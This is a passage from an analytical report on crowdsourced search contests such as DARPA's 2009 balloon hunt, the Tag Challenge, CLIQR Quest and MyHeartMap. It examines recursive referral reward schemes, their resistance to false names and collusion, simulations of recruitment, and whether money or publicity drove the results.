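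Chen and colleagues propose paying nearly everything to the finder and the finder's direct recruiter, with a token sum for everyone further up. The finder's reward is large enough that using false names could not bring in more. The direct recruiter's reward falls with distance from the coordinator, so a recruiter who inserts false names loses by moving further down the chain. The scheme works for any *b* above 1, and its cost grows with the square of the number of rounds.

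Protecting against false names gives up much of what made the recursive incentive attractive. For example, someone living abroad who knows a person with a cousin in Memphis would earn almost nothing for passing the message on. The protection also holds only on average, and people who know enough about how the search will turn out can still profit from false names.

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2020), in *Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism*, found a rule that pays everyone on the chain and never rewards false names. The test for such a rule is simple. Adding one false name turns one position in the chain into two, so those two positions together must never pay more than the original one did. The MIT rule fails because Dave's 2,000 dollars become 2,000 plus 1,000. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the person in position *k* of a chain of *r* people receives

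*δ* × (1 − *α*)^(*k* − 1) × *α*^(*r* − *k*)

where *δ* is the most the coordinator will spend and *α* sets how fast payments fall off along the chain. The table compares this with the MIT rule, using 4,000 dollars for *δ* and 1/3 for *α*, so that recruiters still get half as much as the people they recruit.

| Dollars received | Alice | Bob | Carol | Dave | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT rule | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 250 |
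| MIT rule, Dave adds three false names | 31 | 63 | 125 | 3,750 | 31 |
| Zhang and colleagues' rule | 148 | 296 | 593 | 1,185 | 1,778 |
| Zhang and colleagues' rule, Dave adds three false names | 5 | 11 | 22 | 658 | 3,303 |

Dave now loses money by cheating, but honest finders far from the coordinator also get less. A finder at the bottom of a 14-person chain would get about 21 dollars, compared with 2,000 under the MIT rule.

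The rule also rewards collusion, in which several people on a chain pose as one. Bob, Carol and Dave together receive 2,074 dollars if they are honest and 2,667 dollars if they pose as one person. Under the MIT rule, doing this would reduce their total from 3,500 dollars to 2,000.

Tang and Zhang (2023) prove in *Collusion-proof And Sybil-proof Reward Mechanisms For Query Incentive Networks* that no rule can pay everyone on a chain and also resist both false names and collusion. Let *A*, *B* and *C* be the payments to three neighbors on a chain, and let *X* be what one person would get in their place. To stop collusion, *X* must be no more than *A* + *B* + *C*. To stop false names, *X* must be at least *A* + 2*B* + *C*, because a person can split in two and each half can split again, which counts the middle position twice. Both conditions can hold only if *B* is zero or less. Zhang and colleagues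 had already shown that the only rules that resist both pay fixed sums to the first person and the finder and nothing to anyone in between.

Tang and Zhang also offer a compromise. Under their rule, people can still use false names to increase their reward, but can at most double it, and collusion pays only for groups above a certain size.

They also prove that any rule that pays everyone and resists false names must pay the finder less as the chain gets longer. This is a problem if anyone can join through a public website, as in the balloon hunt. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, Dave would get 4,000 dollars by joining as a seed but only 1,185 through Carol's link, so he would ignore the link and Carol would get nothing. This cannot happen in the models, where nobody can join without an invitation. For an open campaign, checking identities at payout may be a better defense than changing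 the formula.

In *Maximal Information Propagation via Lotteries*, Chen and Li (2021) let participants set the terms. A prize goes to a random person who has heard the news, and people can claim a share of any winnings from those they told. If ten people know and Carol tells three friends on the condition that she gets their winnings, her chance of the prize rises from 1 in 10 to 4 in 13. Everyone else has the same incentive, and competition for reach leads to a stable outcome in which each person takes the smallest permitted cut and tells everyone. Carol gains nothing by inventing false names because she can ask for a larger cut instead. But the lottery works only if the coordinator can confirm that each entrant is real, for example by having them turn up in person. The proof also assumes that everyone has at least three friends to tell.

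### What a sign-up cost

The MIT team promised at most 40,000 dollars in rewards and signed up about 4,400 people before the launch, or roughly 9 dollars per person. If every finder had been a seed, the team would have paid 20,000 dollars, or about 4.50 dollars per person. The 30 to 40 accurate reports cost at most 1,000 to 1,300 dollars each. If the team had lost, it would have paid no rewards. Paying 4,400 people 20 dollars each to spend an afternoon looking would have cost 88,000 dollars whether or not the team won.

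The 9 dollars excludes the team's unpaid work and all the free publicity. That figure was also possible only because the participants bore the risk. DARPA's prize covered the rewards, but a coordinator without a prize to win would have to pay them from its own funds after a success.

The low cost to the coordinator also means that participants had little to gain. In a team of 4,400, one more recruit has about a 1 in 4,400 chance of finding any given balloon, which would earn the recruiter $1,000. Over ten balloons, the recruit is worth about $2.27 to the recruiter if the team is certain to win, and less than 5 cents if it is one of 50 equally good teams. A flat reward does even less harm at this scale, since telling a friend would cost Carol about a fifth of a cent.

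Liu and Miao (2016), in *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems*, cite the balloon hunt as a demonstration of the "surprising efficiency" of designing incentives with game theory. The calculations show that the MIT rule creates an incentive in the right direction, but a tiny one for anyone who calculates their expected reward. People may have responded to the thought of winning 1,000 dollars without working out the odds, or joined for reasons that had little to do with money.

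### What the models leave out

In most of these models, people lose nothing by telling a friend, so any gain, however small, is enough to make them recruit. Tang and Zhang do not model the burden of inviting people, which they leave to future research, but even a little embarrassment about sending friends a strange offer could outweigh $2.27.

In the models, the coordinator is also certain to pay. If people think the chance of payment is only one in ten, every expected payment falls to a tenth of its value. Recruiting would still be the dominant strategy in the five-person game, because all the payoffs shrink in proportion, but only as long as recruiting took no money or effort. People would probably trust a team from a famous university competing for a government prize more than an anonymous account making the same promise.

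The MIT team's model also omits effort, because a participant's chance of finding a balloon doesn't depend on how hard they look. It therefore can't show how much money would persuade someone to give up an afternoon. Chen and colleagues assume that people care only about their average winnings, not about risk. That may be reasonable for a small chance of a prize, but it is much less reasonable for a task that could lead to injury or arrest. In the question-and-answer models, the coordinator can generally recognize a correct answer, which leaves out the false reports that teams had to sort through.

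The purpose of the task also makes no difference in the mathematics. A request to look for a balloon is equivalent to a request to watch a stranger's house if the reward and the chance of success are the same, although a person deciding whether to involve a friend would hardly treat them alike.

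## Whether the money or the publicity did the work

The MIT team and DARPA both studied the result of the balloon hunt. The team credits its payment rule, while DARPA gives more credit to the press. Another coordinator could copy the rule in an afternoon, but could not count on five weeks of publicity from a government agency and the national news.

### The team's evidence from Twitter

Pickard and colleagues base much of their case on about 100 million tweets sent between 10 November and 9 December 2009, which they estimate to be 20 to 30 percent of all public tweets from that time. They kept those containing the word "balloon" and counted how often people mentioned each of five leading teams by its name, website, hashtag or home institution.

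Georgia Tech, which had promised its winnings to charity, got few mentions. George Hotz and Groundspeak, who already had large followings, each got a burst of mentions that soon faded. Mentions of the MIT team climbed to about the level of Hotz's and stayed high until the end of the contest, although the team had started with four people and Hotz with more than 35,000 followers. Mentions of MIT fell after the win, while the press was reporting it. Pickard and colleagues conclude that the incentive produced most of the response and that the MIT name and the press coverage mattered less.

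Publicity may also explain these results. Besides relying on their friends, the four people sent the link to several bloggers, according to Bower in *Digital bounty hunters unleashed*. They also advertised on Slashdot, where a post by mit_team, *MIT and the DARPA Network Challenge*, told readers that "you get money not just for finding balloons" but also for recruiting people who find them. Alex Pentland, who headed the team's laboratory, told MIT News that such posts were "broadcast" media that set off the spread from person to person.

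The comparison with Hotz is also uneven, because he announced his effort an hour before the launch and had no time to build up mentions beforehand. As for the drop after the win, an invitation link was worthless by then, so people had no reason to keep posting it, whatever had made them post it before. The drop does suggest that news stories alone did not make people tweet about the team, but it can't show how many people had joined because of earlier stories. (The caption of the team's graph also has the data ending when DARPA announced the winner, which would leave no time for a drop to show. The tweets they collected run four days longer.)

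Tweets are a poor measure of success. MIT gave people a financial reason to post links and Georgia Tech did not, so MIT would probably get more tweets even if both teams had equally many people looking. A team called DeciNena posted its link in the comments of every blog it could find about the contest. It got little response but located seven balloons, as many as Groundspeak. Pickard and colleagues acknowledge that they could make only limited comparisons between the teams because DARPA had not designed the contest as an experiment. Their counts would be difficult to recheck because Twitter later asked Stanford University to withdraw the data from public access.

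### DARPA's case for press coverage

DARPA saw "little clear decisive advantage" in the strategy or execution of the MIT and Georgia Tech teams over the rest of the field. In its view, far greater media exposure set those two apart. National Public Radio had interviewed the Georgia Tech team, and CNN Headline News interviewed the MIT team on the day of the contest. DARPA also found that in the final days, Facebook sent more visitors to its contest website than any search engine did, and news sites such as the New York Times sent even more.

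DARPA suspected that the fun of the hunt had mattered as much as the money, and proposed holding another hunt without a prize to test this. Pentland came close to agreeing when he told Bower that the scheme offered money, "but perhaps more importantly it builds social capital" between recruiters and the people they invite to something interesting.

The timing of the coverage weakens DARPA's explanation. CNN aired its interview on the Saturday, after almost 4,400 people had joined the MIT team, so it cannot have caused those sign-ups. Journalists may also have picked the team because of its unusual offer, in which case the incentive produced some of the publicity. But the interview could still have brought in people who found balloons that day, and DARPA thought it helped make MIT one of the preferred places to report a sighting.

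The other teams' results suggest that neither money nor coverage guaranteed success, and that a team could do well without one of them. Red Balloon Race is the closest comparison, since its founders also had the MIT name and promised money for referrals. It located eight balloons without wide coverage. Spot Big Red promised money too, but got no coverage and reported only one balloon. Georgia Tech had coverage, paid nobody and located nine, while the Harvard Business School alumni had a story on the ABC News website and located none. These counts are rough, because teams traded sightings and copied them from Twitter.

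Trewhitt recalls in a post for Communications of the ACM that many early teams also planned to pay finders. The Georgia Tech team chose a charity instead, partly because it thought paying finders was unfair to loyal members who happened not to pass a balloon. MIT differed from the other teams by paying the whole chain of recruiters. It signed up about three times as many people in three days as Georgia Tech did in three weeks, but *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge*, which members of the MIT team helped to write, says the causes of that difference are difficult to determine.

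### Where the winning reports came from

The best evidence against crediting the referral payments comes from Rutherford and colleagues, who included two members of the MIT team. They found that the people who found five of the ten balloons had neither joined through a referral link nor recruited anyone else.

Rutherford and colleagues count 611 such lone sign-ups, about 14 percent of participants. If every participant had been equally likely to report a balloon, the chance of a group that size reporting five or more of the ten would have been less than 1 percent. Many of the five had probably seen a balloon before they joined, like the late sign-ups described in Communications of the ACM and most of the people who sent tips to Trewhitt's team.

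Bower reports that participants received about 33,000 dollars, which does not quite fit this account. A finder without a recruiter received 2,000 dollars, and a chain of recruits shared less than 4,000, so five of each would have received less than 30,000 in total. If Bower's figure is right, at most three of the finders had no recruiter.

Even if all five came on their own, money may have influenced them. They had a choice of teams, and MIT was offering 2,000 dollars. Some may have heard about the offer from a participant who hoped for a share. The other five balloons came through referral trees, without which MIT would not have had all ten. But Georgia Tech located nine without paying anyone, so payment was not necessary to find most of the balloons.

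The MIT team's website traffic does not settle the question. Rutherford and colleagues report 100,000 visitors, while MIT News reported "hundreds of thousands" soon after the contest. By either count, the site had more than 20 visitors for each person who signed up. Some came from Slashdot or the news, and others must have clicked on a friend's link and left without signing up.

About 81 percent of the people who signed up used another participant's link. The referral payments can account for at most that share, and probably less, because some people would have shared the link without being paid and some recruits would have heard of the team anyway. So the payments explain the team's size better than they explain who found the balloons.

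### Rerunning the hunt on a computer

Rutherford and colleagues also tested whether the hunt could have succeeded through personal contacts alone. They simulated it on a map that divides the contiguous United States into 7.8 million one-kilometer squares. About 5.1 million of the squares have residents, according to the census.

Each run starts at MIT with as many seeds as the real team recruited at the outset. Every participant then recruits a random number of others. As in the real data, most recruit nobody and a few recruit many. The average is 0.89 recruits per participant, excluding lone sign-ups and the team's own recruiting. The team had recruited 164 people directly, far more than an ordinary participant would.

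Rutherford and colleagues based the delays before recruits act in their simulation on Iribarren and Moro's newsletter campaign, where delays averaged 1.5 days, with a standard deviation of 5.5 days. A few very slow people account for much of that average. In the simulation, half of all recruits act within about nine and a half hours, while some take weeks or months.

The simulation then assigns each recruit a location, using proportions from research on the blogging site LiveJournal. That research found that the average user had eight friends, about 5.5 of whom were friends because they lived nearby, while the other 2.5 could have lived anywhere in the country. For the nearby friends, the chance of a friendship depends on how many people live closer, not on the distance itself. Two people who live 50 kilometers apart are therefore more likely to be friends in the countryside than in a crowded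 urban region, where each has millions of nearer people to befriend.

Each participant also tells 400 passive recruits, who live in places chosen in the same way. The simulation assumes that people notice any balloon within two kilometers of home, because mobile phone data show that people typically travel one or two kilometers in up to twelve hours. A run ends when the team has found all ten balloons or when nobody is left to act.

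In 500 runs with the real balloon locations, the simulated team found all ten balloons 89 percent of the time. The median time for the successful runs was 2.3 days, close to the roughly 48 hours the real team took to win after it began recruiting. Rutherford and colleagues conclude that the result was plausible without mass media and not just a fluke.

The odds look worse for a coordinator with a deadline. The 2.3-day median covers only successful runs, so just under 45 percent of all runs succeeded within that time.

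The assumptions are also generous. The average Facebook user had about 200 friends, and only the most active had as many as 400. In the simulation, every participant in effect tells as many people as a very active user has friends, and all of them are willing to report a balloon. Rutherford and colleagues chose this upper limit to model a successful campaign. When they tried other values, they needed at least 200 passive recruits per participant and a radius of at least two kilometers for a reasonable chance of success. They therefore place the balloon hunt at the limit of what this kind of mobilization can do, since it requires well-connected people who are willing to tell nearly everyone they know, including friends far away.

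If 164 seeds started the search and each participant recruited an average of 0.89 others, the search would involve about 1,500 participants if it continued until recruitment died out, and they would tell about 600,000 passive recruits. That is well above DARPA's estimate of 350,000 for the whole contest, but below the teams' highest estimates.

The passive recruits also make it hard to rule out the effect of the press. The simulation doesn't include mass media, but Rutherford and colleagues acknowledge that it would have the same effect in their model as passive recruitment, so 400 people who heard about the hunt from a friend are equivalent to 400 who read about it in the New York Times. The average of 0.89 also comes from a contest that the press covered heavily, and participants might have recruited fewer people for a task without publicity. The simulation shows that word of mouth could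 have been enough if it had reached this many people, but not that it did reach them.

### Why remote places are hard to search

Rutherford and colleagues then simulated searches for a single balloon in each of 5,000 random places. Searchers needed many more recruits to find a balloon in a sparsely populated area, and were more likely to miss it, because few people live close enough to see it. The surrounding squares are usually almost empty too, so hardly anyone nearby could recruit the few residents.

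Most of a participant's friends live close by, so a chain of recruits that enters a large city tends to stay there and bring in more people to search the same streets. A larger population made it much more likely that someone in a small town would join, but it made almost no difference in a large city. To cover a whole country, a campaign depends on the minority of friends who live far apart.

A crowded place may still be good for hiding, because buildings and crowds make things harder to notice. Rutherford and colleagues assumed that this difficulty grows somewhat faster than population. They calculated that a target is easiest to find where there are between 1,100 and 13,500 people per square kilometer, so Asbury Park in New Jersey would be a worse place to hide than Midtown Manhattan. They did not measure how hard it is to spot things in either place, and an eight-foot red balloon in a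 public park would stand out in both.

### How many people each seed brings in

With a branching factor of 0.89, recruitment in the simulation always dies out. It gets far enough to succeed because it starts with many seeds at once. By the formula for total sign-ups, 1,000 seeds lead to

1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.89) ≈ 9,100 people

If each person recruits an average of 0.80 others, as in the MIT team when lone sign-ups are included, the total is 5,000. That figure is safer for planning, since many people who answer an advertisement will recruit nobody. The MIT team's 845 seeds led to about 4,400 sign-ups, or 5.2 per seed.

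Pickard and colleagues say that their branching factor appears to be close to the tipping point of 1, and that recruitment stopped because the contest ended. But the averages they report follow from the number of trees and people alone. For the whole team, the calculation is

1 − 845 ÷ 4,400 = 0.81

This matches the published 0.80 apart from rounding. Without the 611 lone sign-ups, 234 trees and about 3,789 people remain, which gives 0.94, compared with the published 0.93. Any campaign with these totals would have the same averages, whether it was growing or dying out when it stopped.

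Suppose that ten seeds recruit 20 people, who recruit 40, who recruit 80, who recruit 160, and then the contest ends. Recruitment doubles in every round, but the 310 participants have recruited 300 people, an average of 0.97 each. A campaign that had been shrinking for weeks would have the same average if it also had ten seeds and 310 participants.

Separating the effect of the money from that of the publicity requires comparing successive rounds of recruitment. Rutherford and colleagues, who had the MIT team's data, report that after a large first round, each person recruited well under one other on average, and the recruitment trees steadily died out. That average may be slightly too low, because the last people to join had only a few hours to recruit anyone. Still, it gives no reason to think recruitment would have kept going by itself.

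The number of sign-ups is the number of seeds multiplied by the average number of sign-ups per seed. Publicity mostly affects the first number, and referral payments presumably raise the second. If the MIT team had attracted its 845 seeds but none had recruited anyone, it would have had 845 members. If it had started with only the 164 people it recruited directly, and each had led to 5.2 sign-ups, it would have had about 850. It needed both the large number of seeds and the recruiting to reach 4,400, so there is no simple answer to whether the money or the publicity was responsible.

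The MIT team's own mathematical model includes both publicity and payments. In the 2010 version of their paper, Pickard and colleagues describe a coordinator who decides whom to reach directly through advertising and how much to pay each participant, with one budget for both. They analyze only the payments and leave the choice of first recruits to other researchers.

If a coordinator's branching factor stays below 1, the number of sign-ups depends mainly on how many seeds it can reach. At MIT's rate, 100,000 sign-ups would take about 19,000 seeds. DARPA and the press helped supply seeds in 2009, and Hotz and Groundspeak had followers they could ask. A coordinator with money but no audience would have to buy advertising, pay people who do have an audience, or offer something journalists want to write about.

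### Political division and where to start

The location of the seeds also matters. Rutherford and colleagues revisited the question in 2020 by simulating a campaign that needs at least one participant in every state. They modeled it on FiftyNifty, a 2017 effort to get people across the country to contact their representatives. This time they used the results of the 2016 presidential election and Facebook data on how many friendships link each pair of counties.

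The campaign starts with 1,000 Democrats in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT is. Each participant invites an average of 0.9 friends in other states. Friends share the same politics about three quarters of the time, adjusted for how their county voted. Invited friends always join if they share the recruiter's politics, and join with probability 1 − *α* if they don't. Here *α* measures polarization, from 0, where politics makes no difference, to 1, where nobody accepts an invitation from the other side.

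Rutherford and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times for each level of polarization, and the success rate fell steadily as polarization rose. The seed arithmetic shows why. In an evenly divided county, about a quarter of invitations cross the political divide, so the branching factor is roughly

0.9 × (1 − *α* ÷ 4)

Without polarization, each participant recruits 0.9 others on average, so 1,000 seeds lead to 10,000 participants. The average falls to 0.79 with *α* at 0.5, which gives about 4,700 participants, and to 0.68 with *α* at 1, which gives about 3,100. A campaign that loses a quarter of its invitations therefore loses more than two thirds of its participants, because the people who refuse would have recruited others. The losses are greatest in states that are both small and Republican, and Wyoming was the hardest to reach from Massachusetts. Any other reason for refusing a certain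 kind of recruiter, such as distrust of strangers' money, would presumably have a similar effect.

Rutherford and colleagues then moved the 1,000 seeds to the most populous county of each state in turn, with *α* at 0.5. Alaska was the best place to start and Delaware the worst. A state's own politics did not explain the difference. States whose friendships were spread evenly over the other states did better, but the correlation with success was 0.54, so this accounts for less than a third of the variation between states.

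A coordinator working from a distance could advertise in all 50 states or approach groups that already have members everywhere, as Groundspeak had in 2009. The simulation did not test this, since all 1,000 seeds always started in the same county, but with seeds in Wyoming, recruitment would not have to reach the state through a chain of friends from Massachusetts.

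## Later search contests and how often they succeeded

The balloon hunt was held only once, so its success can't show how often this kind of search works. Over the following decade, government agencies and universities held several more open contests, and members of the winning MIT team entered some of them. No team found every target in the later searches that had a fixed number of targets.

### Five people in five cities

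The Tag Challenge of 31 March 2012 gave teams twelve hours to find and photograph five volunteers playing jewel thieves in Washington, New York, London, Stockholm and Bratislava. Graduate students from six countries organized the contest with funding from the US State Department, and the prize was $5,000.

At 8 a.m. local time, the organizers posted a photograph and short description of each "suspect", who then followed an itinerary meant to resemble an ordinary day. The one in New York started at Columbia University, had breakfast at a nearby cafe, took the subway to the World Trade Center site and went shopping. The suspects wore T-shirts with the contest logo and a code that had to be legible in a team's photograph. They made no attempt to hide, but they kept moving, so a team could never rule out a place it had already checked.

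A team called CrowdScanner won by finding three of the five suspects. None of its members was in any of the five cities, and two of them, Manuel Cebrian and Iyad Rahwan, had worked on MIT's balloon hunt. *Global Manhunt Pushes the Limits of Social Mobilization*, by Rahwan, Dsouza and colleagues, describes the rewards the team promised to pay if it won. Anyone who photographed a suspect would get $500, and the person who had recruited them would get $100. Recruiters would also get $1 for each person they signed up, limited to the first 2,000 recruits overall. The payments would have totaled $5,000 if recruits had found all five suspects and 2,000 people had joined through referrals.

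This was an ordinary referral fee, not the recursive incentive, so someone who knew nobody in the five cities could expect little more than a dollar for each person they signed up.

The first photograph came from Bratislava about three hours into the search there. The team had given up on that city because it thought too few people there spoke English. Around 1 p.m. in New York, a Harvard graduate student found the second suspect in Grand Central Station. The third photograph arrived after 7 p.m., less than an hour before the deadline in Washington. David Alan Grier, a professor at George Washington University, had noticed that the suspect there was holding a giant coffee mug in her picture. He checked a few coffee shops on his way home and found her leaving one.

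*Global manhunt pushes limits of social mobilization* (Patringenaru and Al Zarei, 2012) reports that the Bratislava finder, a computer scientist, had heard of the team through Slashdot, and the other two finders through mailing lists. It doesn't mention a recruiter for any of the three, although a mailing list message could have contained somebody's referral link. As in the balloon hunt, referral payments may have had little to do with who made the finds.

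Fewer than 50 people liked the team's Facebook page, which brought about 500 visits to the team's website during the contest and the 24 hours before it. Most visitors came from a post on Slashdot and from comments the team had left in online forums. In Popular Science's *How To Track Down International Jewel Thieves Via Facebook*, Cebrian estimated after only a brief look at the data that mainstream media sites had been 100 to 1,000 times more effective than individuals. The estimate seems to compare one news site with one person, so it doesn't show what share of recruits came from the press.

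None of the rival teams found more than one suspect. One of them, TeamRave, promised the finder the full $1,000 available for each suspect and offered recruiters nothing. Another, Tag Team, offered $400 to the finder and $100 to the recruiter, with the other $500 going to charity. It sent unsolicited tweets to many people and organizations in the target cities, and most of them ignored it. (Someone also attacked CrowdScanner during the contest.)

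Tag Team and CrowdScanner paid the same for referrals, apart from the extra dollar for each sign-up, so referral pay probably doesn't explain the difference in results. Rahwan and colleagues give more weight to credibility. Someone who has photographed a suspect must know that a team exists, trust it to pay, and expect it to win. CrowdScanner had university affiliations, press coverage and a previous win, which an unknown coordinator would lack.

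Cebrian told Popular Science that he couldn't say whether the team had been lucky to find three suspects or unlucky to miss two. Five suspects are too few to tell. If the team had the same independent chance of finding each suspect, finding three of the five would be consistent with a chance from about 15 to 95 percent. If that chance were 60 percent, the team would find all five about 8 percent of the time.

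Rahwan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such methods can find "any person (who isn't particularly hiding) in less than 12 hours". That claim goes well beyond their result, because two people who weren't hiding spent twelve hours in public without any team finding them. One of them was in London, an hour from the team's members in Southampton.

### Were people aiming their messages?

In the balloon hunt, nobody knew where to look, so participants had little reason to prefer one distant friend to another. The Tag Challenge named the cities in advance, so a participant in Chicago could single out a cousin in Stockholm instead of writing to everyone. Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues (2013), in *Targeted social mobilization in a global manhunt*, estimate that about one message in three was targeted this way during the most urgent period.

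They started with 1,263 tweets about the contest, leaving out those from the teams. They counted a tweet as targeted if it mentioned a particular user by name, since Twitter alerts that person. The share of such tweets rose to about 70 percent as the contest approached. Of the users mentioned, the share who were within 25 kilometers of the center of a target city rose to about 65 percent. Multiplying the two gives

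0.70 × 0.65 ≈ 0.46

By this measure, about 46 percent of messages reached a target city. But London and New York receive many messages anyway, so Rutherford and colleagues needed to know how many would arrive there if senders weren't aiming for a target city.

To find out, they simulated a message moving between 280 metropolitan areas worldwide. They used the number of flights between cities as a stand-in for how much people in those cities communicate. At each step, with probability *g*, the message goes to whichever connected city is closest to a target. Otherwise, it moves at random, with busier routes more likely, or stays in the same city. When *g* is zero, the message spends 5 percent of its time in the target cities. To get close to the 46 percent seen on Twitter, *g* has to be about 30 percent.

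The "one in three" figure is therefore the setting that makes the simulation match the tweets. Nobody read the messages to count how many were aimed. Rutherford and colleagues consider the figure a lower bound because the simulated message can use any link to a target city, even a weak one.

It may also be too high. The simulated message travels all over the world, whereas many of the people tweeting about the contest probably lived in the target cities. A New Yorker who mentions a colleague across the street looks like someone aiming at New York. A mention may also be ordinary conversation rather than an attempt to recruit. Judging by the reported significance levels, each of the two rising trends on Twitter is based on only about eight daily figures.

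Even if the estimate is right, it covers everyone who tweeted about the contest, not just CrowdScanner's recruits. It also can't show whether targeting specific cities helped, because people could also target London and Stockholm, where nobody found the suspects.

### Seven codes and almost no publicity

Five weeks before the Tag Challenge, DARPA started the CLIQR Quest (Cash for Locating and Identifying Quick Response codes), a contest that resembled the balloon hunt but had no publicity campaign. DARPA displayed seven QR codes in public places around the United States and offered $40,000 to the first entrant to submit all of them within two weeks. Each code stood for something needed after a disaster, such as water, fuel or a generator.

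DARPA announced the contest on Twitter when it began, with no publicity beforehand. *The DARPA Challenge That Didn't Go Viral* (Gianchandani, 2012) quotes DARPA's deputy director, Kaigham Gabriel, who called this "zero excitation" and the opposite of the balloon hunt.

Nobody submitted all seven codes. Erin Hewett, a doctoral student in biomedical engineering, had three within 18 hours, and nobody did better in the rest of the two weeks. DARPA paid her three sevenths of the prize, or $17,143 (DARPA 2012). She got one of her codes from another participant and shared some of the money with them.

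Participants found all seven codes between them, but the contest failed because nobody combined their finds. Only three people submitted any codes to DARPA's website, compared with 922 submissions in the balloon hunt. A coordinator needs people to report what they find, and all to the same place.

The comparison suggests that publicity matters, but it isn't a clean test. The quest did get some late publicity, as MSNBC.com and CNN covered it while it was running. A barcode is also much harder to notice than an eight-foot balloon, and a two-week deadline gives people less reason to act immediately than a contest everyone expects to end by evening.

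### Defibrillators in Philadelphia

The MyHeartMap Challenge required more work from its participants. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania wanted a map of Philadelphia's automated external defibrillators, which bystanders can use to restart a heart. To report a defibrillator, a participant had to guess which building might have one, go there, find an employee who knew where it was and get permission to photograph it.

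The contest ran for eight weeks from 31 January 2012. The organizers offered $10,000 for the most devices and $50 for the first report of each of 200 devices they had secretly chosen. They advertised heavily in print and on the radio, and a local newspaper published daily clues.

In a city of 1.5 million people, 313 individuals and teams registered. They reported 852 different devices, including 376 that neither the organizers nor the manufacturers had known about. Participants found 123 of the 200 secret devices, or 62 percent. This is a better measure of how thorough the search was, because the organizers knew how many secret devices there were to find. Many of the other known devices participants missed were in places with restricted access, such as nursing homes and jails.

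About 42 percent of the 852 devices came in during the first week and 80 percent within four weeks. A coordinator who needed only a partial map could have stopped halfway through and lost little.

Two people made about half of the roughly 1,500 submissions. According to Penn Medicine, a communications analyst and a high school athletic director each located more than 400 devices and received $9,000. Only 8 percent of reports came from a participant's home ZIP code, so people were going out to search, not just reporting what they passed every day.

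Cebrian and Rahwan also led a team, HeartCrowd, in this contest. Team member Naroditskiy invited readers to join in *Incentives for citizen scientists* and explained that the team was taking part to study how to reward people for recruiting others and for checking reports. HeartCrowd was not among the winners. Referral pay may be less useful when the work is slow and a few determined people can do much of it themselves.

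Of the 203 participants who gave details about themselves, 71 percent said they took part to contribute to an important cause, 58 percent for fun and 43 percent for money. They could choose more than one answer. A coordinator with a less appealing purpose would presumably attract fewer people.

### Projects with less to count

DARPA also tried crowdsourcing in the war in Afghanistan. Its Nexus 7 program combined intelligence data to predict insurgent attacks, and a related project called More Eyes collected information from Afghan civilians in 2011. The idea came partly from a group of Americans who ran a bar in Jalalabad. Foreigners there could get free beer by contributing maps, photographs or other data to a shared hard drive (Weinberger, 2017).

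In More Eyes, project workers gave GPS phones to Afghans, many of whom worked for aid organizations, and held contests to map streets and buildings in two provinces. The winning teams kept their phones. Nobody told the participants that the project was meant to supply the military with intelligence.

*Mai Tais, More Eyes, and Mercenaries* (Poulson, 2023) reports that the most successful trial collected more than 12,000 text messages through a partnership with a local radio station. In another, US forces broadcast questions such as "what is the biggest threat to your village?" twice a day from eight places near the Pakistani border, along with a phone number for replies. These trials show that people will answer questions broadcast on the radio, which is much easier than searching for something. The number of messages doesn't show how many people sent them.

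In their 2020 retrospective, Rutherford and colleagues call the 2017 FiftyNifty campaign a "negative experience" and blame political polarization, but they support that explanation with simulations rather than data on who took part. They also list Black Rock Atlas, a 2018 search at the Burning Man festival in Nevada, and describe its lesson as "social media needs mass media". Without counts of participants or finds, it is hard to judge from either case how well this kind of recruitment works.

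### How often a coordinator could expect to succeed

Four of the contests had results that can be compared with a known number of targets.

| Contest | Targets | Time allowed | Main prize | Best entrant | All entrants together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon hunt, 2009 | 10 balloons | Up to a week | $40,000 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| MyHeartMap, 2012 | Defibrillators, 200 of them secretly chosen | Eight weeks | $10,000 | More than 400 devices | 123 of the 200 |
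| CLIQR Quest, 2012 | 7 codes | Two weeks | $40,000 | 3 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Tag Challenge, 2012 | 5 people | 12 hours | $5,000 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Participants together found at least 60 percent of the targets in every contest, but the balloon hunt was the only one in which a single entrant ended up with all of them. Partial success is useful for some purposes, such as mapping a city's defibrillators, where a map with 62 percent of them could save lives. A search for one missing child cannot partly succeed.

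The balloon hunt is also the best known of these contests, largely because a team found all ten balloons in nine hours. Before it began, Peter Lee, the DARPA official in charge, worried most that no team would find them all. If none had, fewer people would now cite the contest as evidence of what strangers can do.

Looking at the winner of a contest adds to the problem. Suppose that 50 teams enter and each has an independent 2 percent chance of finding everything. The chance that at least one succeeds is

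1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

The contest would probably produce an impressive winner, even though any particular team would almost certainly fail. Real teams differ in skill and share information, so these numbers are only an illustration. But a coordinator with its own task is like a single team, so the best result among 50 teams is a poor guide to what it should expect.

Cebrian's record of one complete success in four attempts gives some idea of how often experienced teams succeed. The success was the balloon hunt. He then led a team that failed to finish DARPA's 2011 Shredder Challenge, a contest to reconstruct shredded documents for which almost 9,000 teams registered (DARPA, 2011). HeartCrowd did not win in Philadelphia, and CrowdScanner found three of five suspects.

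Mass media also seems to help. Rutherford and colleagues draw this lesson from MyHeartMap, the CLIQR Quest and Black Rock Atlas, although none of the contests tested it by changing only the publicity. MyHeartMap attracted only 313 entrants despite weeks of newspaper and radio coverage, so coverage does not guarantee many entrants when the task is laborious.

All four contests had a well-known sponsor, which probably made people more willing to take part. Rutherford and colleagues recommend having one for that reason. The newest contest on their list dates from 2018, so the results may not apply to current platforms.

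Rutherford and colleagues think such contests are worth running even when they fail, which they call "likely (and fine)", because a contest can reveal problems that nobody expected. In their view, the balloon hunt and its successors gave warning of misinformation, sabotage and political division online before these became everyday concerns. They compare open contests to hiring friendly hackers to break into a computer system, and argue that otherwise companies test new technology on all of society by releasing it. They call for another decade of contests, this time to study AI.

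This is a good reason to hold contests only if organizers publish their failures in as much detail as their successes. DARPA did so for the CLIQR Quest and even reported how many people submitted a code. The FiftyNifty retrospective contains a lesson about polarization but doesn't show how many people joined or which states they came from, so readers can't tell whether polarization was the problem or too few people were interested to begin with.

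## False reports and sabotage in open contests

A contest open to strangers also admits people who want a team to fail. In the balloon hunt, a team needed all ten locations to win, so participants had reason to keep a sighting secret until they had the other nine, or to send rivals to the wrong city with false reports. Norman Whitaker of DARPA called the hunt "a huge game theory simulation", Discover reported.

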